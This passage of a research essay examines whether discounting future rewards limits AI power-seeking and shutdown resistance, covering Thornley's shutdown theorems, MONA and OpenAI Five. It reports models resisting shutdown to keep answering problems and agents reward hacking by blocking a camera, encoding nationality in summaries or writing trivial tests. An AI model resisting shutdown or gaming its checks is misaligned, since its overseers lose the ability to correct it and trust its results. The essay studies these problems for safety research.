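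A designer can also cancel the effect of a low γ without meaning to. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that for any reward function and discount factor between 0 and 1, there is another reward function that makes exactly the same policies optimal at a different discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 1 unit of reward now, or spend this step preparing and receive 10 units at the next step. At γ = 0.95, preparing is worth 9.5 units, so the agent prepares. At γ = 0.05, it is worth 0.5 units, so the agent takes the 1 unit. If the designer adds a reward of 9 units for preparing, it is worth 9.5 units even at γ = 0.05, and the agent prepares. A steep discount rate therefore offers little protection if the agent is rewarded for each step towards power.

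### Patience and the off switch

If people could always turn a system off, they could more safely let it plan further ahead. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of Thornley's theorems shows that patience makes this harder.

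His example is an agent that wants to discover facts. To be useful, it should at least prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first.

1. The agent prefers discovering 0 facts and then 101 to discovering 50 and then 0, even if it will be shut down after the second step in both cases.
2. It sees no difference between discovering 50 facts, then none, then shutting down, and discovering 50 facts and shutting down immediately afterwards.
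3. It therefore prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by shutdown.
4. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up the 50 facts, it will.

With a constant discount factor of γ per step, this agent would sacrifice up to 101γ facts at the first step to stay on for the second, or about 10 facts at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It would sacrifice up to the same number for ordinary work that yields 101 facts at the second step. Lowering γ to make the agent less willing to protect itself therefore makes it equally less willing to do slow but valuable work.

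The theorem assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, that its rankings are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it cares only about its utility at each step and when it shuts down. Depending on its preferences, such an agent may make sacrifices to cause a shutdown rather than prevent one. Thornley considers deliberate impatience promising, but warns that any degree of it will reduce either the agent's usefulness or people's ability to shut it down. An agent with no patience at all would look to people as if it were "flailing wildly", because each of its steps may last only a moment. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering with the button actually requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

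He also points out that a safe but useless design would not solve the problem, because developers might instead build useful agents that nobody can shut down. This is a more specific version of the competition objection, in which developers select the patient systems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that theorems like these show that people would struggle to stop a catastrophe. His dog would rather eat the unpleasant things it finds in the street, but drops them when he tells it to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running and still obey a request to stop, which would violate the assumption that it cares only about its utility and when it is shut down. Thornley had considered training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but feared that the dislike might not cover methods of interference nobody had trained against, or might give way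 when the stakes were high enough.

Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would hinder many goals an agent might have, so an agent with those goals would have less reason to resist a shutdown that prevented one. Steep discounting undermines this source of safety. An agent with a half-life of 25 days gives a catastrophe two years away about one five-hundred-millionth of its full weight, so, like the AI whose plans stopped after a thousand years, it would have little reason to avoid causing one.

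An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, also suggests that a discount rate would have to be extremely steep to prevent resistance. They gave 13 AI models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) found ways to avoid shutdown and answer more problems in 88% to 95% of cases. If those problems were ten minutes away, a rate of ρ = 10 a year would have reduced their weight by only 0.02%. Clearer instructions worked much better. Explicitly asking the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though only to 72% in Grok 4. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down.

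One proposal that might also avoid the trade-off is to train an agent to have preferences only between futures of the same length. The agent could then be very patient about what it does while it is running, but have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions proposed for the shutdown problem considerably reduce a system's performance, so whether to use them depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown.

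### A hard limit on what counts

Unlike an exponential rate, a hard limit gives no weight to rewards that come after it. In the threshold example, a limit of 30 days would make an agent ignore a year-long takeover, whatever it yields, but would not stop one that takes a week.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed an early design that builds the limit into the agent's surroundings. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise only the reward it receives during the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. Anything the agent arranged in the outside world could benefit it only after the door opened, too late to increase that episode's reward. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside, provided that the room stays sealed and the agent correctly understands where its rewards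 come from.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies the limit during training and does not use the room. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. In a multi-step reward hack, the early steps make a later reward possible, for example by disabling the system that checks the agent's work.

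Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an agent to choose actions that lead to high total reward over the whole task. MONA makes two changes:

1. Training strengthens each action only according to the reward for that step, as if γ were 0. Later rewards have no effect on it.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer's approval forms part of the reward for that step, before anyone sees how the action turns out.

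The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. The added approval works like the 9 units for preparing in the earlier example, where a far-sighted reward made an impatient agent behave patiently. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer at the present step.

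MONA limits what training reinforces, whereas a discount rate could be written directly into a system's terminal preferences. MONA therefore doesn't guarantee what the resulting system's preferences will be. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons that did not come from this stage of training.

### How MONA performed

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments designed to encourage reward hacking. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training applied each reward to earlier actions.

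In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model did, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

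In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Given a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it described the finances as healthy. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it called the same margin extremely low. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

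In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in two and collect the reward twice.

Suppose the honest push takes 5 steps, while the cheat gets its first box in after 10 steps and its second after 15. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, an agent with discount factor γ will be honest if γ^5 is greater than γ^10 + γ^15, which requires γ to be below about 0.91. If the second box were worth 100 times as much, γ would have to be below 0.62. A designer would therefore need to know the size of the prize to choose a safe discount factor. With MONA, the prize makes no difference, because the steps that block the camera earn no approval.

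*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined this environment. Its figures for ordinary training and for MONA with exact approval come from data the original team released. Heath then trained his own agents, with approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
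| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Learned approval prevented cheating in the best run, but the agent usually failed to do anything useful. Heath recognises that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work, and he repeated few of them. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring the cheating back.

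### What the limit depends on

MONA's safety depends on where its approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval in the loan task on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who approves only steps they could follow up themselves gives the most protection but also restricts the agent most. At the other extreme, if the overseer waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

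The overseer's foresight also limits how good the agent's plans can be. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. Because of this limit, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose plans people might be unable to judge.

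Designers can loosen the limit by counting the rewards of the next M steps in training. In Camera Dropbox, a larger M tended to improve performance but made cheating more common. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a larger M to do the task at all, though they could still find a value that gave good performance without cheating. More accurate approval therefore lets designers use a smaller M.

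A more capable agent may be able to do more in one step, even if its horizon is limited to the same number of steps. MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that each step must be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. They say the step might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman system, but they don't know how short.

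## Discounting in trained AI systems

MONA's designers choose how far back training carries each reward. Anyone who trains a system by reinforcement learning makes a similar choice by setting the discount factor γ. Tyler imagined a machine whose terminal preferences include a discount rate, but γ is a number in the training program that engineers can change from day to day.

### A setting in the training program

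A reinforcement learning program lets a system act, records the rewards, and scores each action by the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. It then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. After training, the program no longer computes the discounted sum. The discount factor γ helped shape the system's parameters, but the system need not contain γ or any discount function.

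Suppose every choice in a training game is between 10 points now and 20 points five steps later. Any γ above 0.87 favours waiting, so a training program that uses γ = 0.9 teaches the network to wait. The network might then behave like an agent with γ = 0.9, like one with γ = 0.99, or like one that always takes the larger reward, because all three make the same choices in the training game. They would not all make the same choice between 10 points now and 100 points in 60 steps. The later reward is worth 0.18 points at γ = 0.9 and 55 points at γ = 0.99, so the first agent would take the 10 points and the other two would wait.

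The γ in the program may not reflect what the designers want. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a γ below 1 often gives better results, especially early in training, even on problems that clearly call for looking far ahead. Many algorithms also learn faster with a lower γ, so it can help to start near zero and raise it once the system has learned something. A low γ used this way serves to aid learning, like the planning factor that Jiang and colleagues kept below their evaluation factor.

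Training with a low γ can still produce an impatient system. If a network was never rewarded for waiting in training, it will probably not wait afterwards. But goal preservation, the third premise of Tyler's argument, would protect only the preferences the system acquired, so it gives the system no reason to defend γ, a number in a training program that no longer runs.

### How engineers lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon

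OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The system acted on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions per game.

OpenAI (2018) reported gradually raising the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run of OpenAI Five. The weight given to a future reward halves every ln 2/(−ln γ) steps. This half-life is 346 steps, or 46 seconds of game time, at γ = 0.998, and 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes, at γ = 0.9997. For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced OpenAI Five's training algorithm was half a second.

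The version that beat the champions came from a later, ten-month run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines the system's horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to about 37%. The engineers raised this horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. The table converts both runs to the same measures and adds the weight, at the start of a 45-minute game, of a reward received at the end.

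| Training run | γ per step | Delay at which 37% of the weight is left | Half-life | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run, start | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 2.5 × 10^−18 |
| Earlier run, end | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
| Ten-month run, start | 0.9978 | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | 3 × 10^−20 |
| Ten-month run, end | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 0.04 |

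*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the final γ as 1 − 1/6300, which matches the 14 minutes. It also reports that training adjusted the network over stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The system can still learn long plans from such short stretches because it also learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. An action that improves the estimate earns credit immediately, even if the reward is minutes away.

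Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. The agent won more often with longer horizons, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried, although the gains became smaller. They began with a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

The engineers made these changes, usually when they saw the system's improvement level off. Skill and horizon therefore grew together, but the system did not lengthen its own horizon. It also could not have resisted the change, because it could only make moves in Dota. This case provides no evidence about whether an agent able to edit or protect its own γ would do so.

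The last increase in OpenAI Five's horizon may not have been necessary. OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch in two months, raising its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

The system's rewards also contributed to its far-sighted play. OpenAI saw the system give up gold to gain control of the map, and took this as evidence that it was optimising over a long horizon. But the engineers also rewarded kills, wealth and other signs of progress along the way. Such rewards, like the 9 units for preparing in the earlier power-seeking example, can lead a learner towards a distant goal even if it discounts future rewards fairly steeply.

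### Letting the learning process adjust γ

Xu and colleagues automated part of the engineers' job. Their method repeats three steps during training:

1. The program updates the network on one batch of experience, using the current γ.
2. It tests the updated network on a second batch, scoring the results with a reference discount factor that never changes.
3. It calculates how a slightly different γ in the first step would have changed that score, and moves γ in the direction that raises it.

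In one small demonstration, a chain of states alternated between a reliable reward of 0.1 and random noise that averaged zero. The method learned a separate γ for each state, with a reference factor of 1. It learned a high γ where the reliable reward came next and a low γ where the noise came next. The low values kept the noise out of the estimates by cutting off the sum of rewards there, and did not reflect impatience. On 57 Atari games, the method set a new record for performance after 200 million frames of training.

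Here the learning process adjusted γ, but the researchers chose the reference discount factor for evaluating each adjustment. With a short-sighted reference factor, the method would favour whatever γ produced the best short-term results. The researchers could also choose a reference factor more far-sighted than the original problem required, perhaps one that spanned many games.

When γ changes, the network's old estimates of future reward become wrong, so Xu and colleagues give the network the current γ as an input, and it learns suitable behaviour for a range of values. The network can then play patiently or impatiently depending on the γ it receives, and it would be odd to call any one value its terminal preference.

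### Language models and the end of the episode

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token usually counts as a step and each response as an episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, so they do not discount within an episode. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls this common practice.

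Developers who train language models without discounting (γ = 1) do so because the reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks whether the answer is correct. If γ were 0.999, a correct answer would earn about 37% of its reward after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% after 10,000. With γ = 1, it earns the full reward at any length. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) also explains the choice as a way to avoid penalising long answers.

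OpenAI Five's engineers started with a lower γ and raised it. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this would be impractical for language models, because a low γ would suppress the final reward, which is often the only one, and changing γ would keep shifting the scale of the rewards during training. All this evidence concerns published research and training frameworks, so it does not settle which settings companies use for their leading models.

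Some researchers discount future rewards, mainly to save computation. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four models with and without a discount. On average, the discounted models were as accurate and gave shorter answers, but discounting too steeply made models favour short answers over correct ones.

*GEM* (2025) applied γ to each turn of a guessing game instead of each token. The model had to find a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With a smaller γ, it took fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed when each guess halves the remaining range, which is the best strategy. Because this discount counts turns, a turn that takes an hour reduces the value of later rewards no more than one that takes a second.

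*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the closest thing to induced impatience. It used separate discount factors for separate rewards. A low γ worked best for the repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the repeated words. A low γ on the correctness reward made the model switch approaches more often and quickly give up on those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. One model can therefore learn under two discount factors at once, with no more reason to call one the model's own than the other.

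### What bounds the horizon without a discount

With γ = 1, the sum of rewards stays finite because the episode ends. Training gives full weight to every reward before the end and no weight to anything after it. The AI in Yudkowsky's example weighted rewards the same way, with a cutoff at a thousand years, but a language model's cutoff may come after one answer.

Suppose a model learns to program in episodes that end when a set of tests runs. If its code passes, it gets the same reward whether the code is clean or so tangled that someone else will need a month to repair it. Its developers could lengthen the episode so that the model must add three more features to its own code, and tangled code would then reduce its later rewards. Or they could keep the episode short and have a grader predict how easy the code will be to maintain, much as the overseer in MONA approves steps for their expected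 usefulness.

In each case, developers change the horizon by changing the length of the task, the maximum number of tokens or turns, or what the grader looks for. Faster hardware alone doesn't change it, because the episode contains the same number of tokens however quickly the model produces them. Greater capability can extend the horizon indirectly, because developers have a reason to set longer tasks for a model that can work usefully for longer.

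The end of an episode limits only what reinforcement learning rewards. Before that stage, language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including business plans, wills and arguments about the climate. A model could pick up a concern for distant outcomes from this text, or a habit of writing as if it had one, and reinforcement learning on short tasks might not remove either.

### Asking models to choose between sooner and later

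Researchers have tried to measure language models' time preferences with the kind of questions psychologists ask people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. If a model starts choosing to wait when the 12-month offer reaches $2,000, for example, it gives money a year away half the weight of money now.

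They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the exponential curve did not. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

This conclusion depends on the discount curve's steepness as well as its shape. Suppose, for illustration, that a hyperbolic curve gives money n months away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1n), and an exponential curve matches it at 12 months, where both give 0.45. At 60 months the hyperbolic weight is 0.14 and the exponential weight is 0.02, so the hyperbolic curve gives the far future more weight by comparison. But a much steeper hyperbolic curve could give year five almost no weight, so a hyperbolic shape alone does not make a model patient.

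Studies comparing how steeply language models and people discount have reached opposite results. *LLM economicus* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people, using sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's.

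Their models' hyperbolic rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment loses half its value after a delay of more than 200 days in the models' answers and about 77 days in people's. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that models grew more patient between 2024 and 2026. In the later study, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a smaller model favour the present more and a larger one favour it less.

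A discount rate fitted to a model's choices may also reveal little about how the model weighs delay. Anyone who discounts in the ordinary way should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows, and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both and found that most models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern. An algorithm can still fit a rate to such answers, but that rate does not describe a stable trade-off between sooner and later payments.

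### Rewording, deadlines and steering

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how easily a prompt could change a model's choices. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt encouraged attention to the future. They also tended to choose later options when they answered as an AI making its own decision. An assistant that serves both savers and spenders should adapt like this, but a preference that changes with the prompt is unlikely to be the fixed rate that Tyler feared.

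*EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices and scored how reliably the model followed that rate. In another test, the prompt gave the user's interest rate and the model had to apply it. A model could pass that test at both 5% and 50%, so passing would show that it can apply a given discount rate without showing that it has one of its own.

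Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for a similar ability. They asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years on behalf of someone with a deadline. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model they studied closely, chose the larger sum about half the time. The order of the options largely determined its answer, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

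When the question contained no deadline, the same model's preference did not change when the researchers swapped the options. A model can therefore pass a rewording test in one setting and fail it in a closely related one. Of the 30 models the researchers compared, only leading commercial ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models reached that level with a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

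The researchers also changed Qwen's choices by altering its internal state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed pattern to those numbers at one layer multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the opposite pattern made the model favour the short term. The person running the model could therefore move its apparent horizon without further training or the model's cooperation. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse.

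Such answers may not predict what a model does during a long task, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many steps to future work. One could test this by giving a model a week's budget of computing time and seeing whether it uses some early to save more later. If models that prefer $1,000 now also failed to make that early investment, the questionnaire would be measuring something that guides their actions.

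### Why the answers do not reveal terminal discounting

Choices between payments are a bad test of terminal discounting, because an early payment can earn interest. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to $1,276 in five years, so a model that chooses $1,000 now over $1,200 in five years may only be accounting for interest. It may also be allowing for the risk that the later payment never arrives. The hyperbolic curve in GPT-4o's answers can also be explained without terminal discounting, since Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent with noisy forecasts produces such a curve, as does an agent unsure of its hazard rate.

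The simplified clean-water case from the LessWrong debate would work better. In it, one family is guaranteed a year of clean water in 2030 and another is guaranteed the same in 2031. If a model still favoured 2030 however the researcher worded the question, its preference would be harder to explain by interest or risk.

But a language model could favour 2030 because it is reproducing the impatience common in human writing. To count as a terminal preference, the discounting would also have to guide the model's actions when nobody had asked about timing. For Tyler's argument to apply, a model able to change its own training would have to judge the change by that preference and keep discounting. The questionnaires test neither condition. They can't rule out terminal discounting either, since a model might act on different preferences from the ones it reports.

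### The length of a task and the reach of a preference

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the widely quoted term "time horizon" for the length of task a model can complete, which is unrelated to discounting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and recorded which ones each model could complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For o3 this was about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

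The hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model may need far fewer. They measure the task's difficulty, not how far into the future the model plans or values outcomes. A model could complete a task that would take a person a month while giving no weight to what happens afterward, or fail at a ten-minute task while preferring distant rewards to immediate ones.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would multiply task length about tenfold in a year. These figures are second-hand and best read as approximate.

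The measure is also imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for the newest models, because it had few tasks hard enough to test them. Horizons also vary by kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

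Agents do worse on everyday research than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real work. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show that either measurement is wrong, but success on METR tasks that would take a person a working week clearly doesn't imply success on every task of that length.

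METR's update also had models design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to the article, reinforcement learning works best when a program can check success automatically, and is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction.

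This difficulty limits how far developers can extend the horizon in training. They can wait for the result of a week-long episode, but they can't wait 20 years to find out whether a decision was wise. For outcomes that distant, they have to base the reward on a prediction, and the model then learns to care, or to act as if it cared, about whatever the predictor takes into account.
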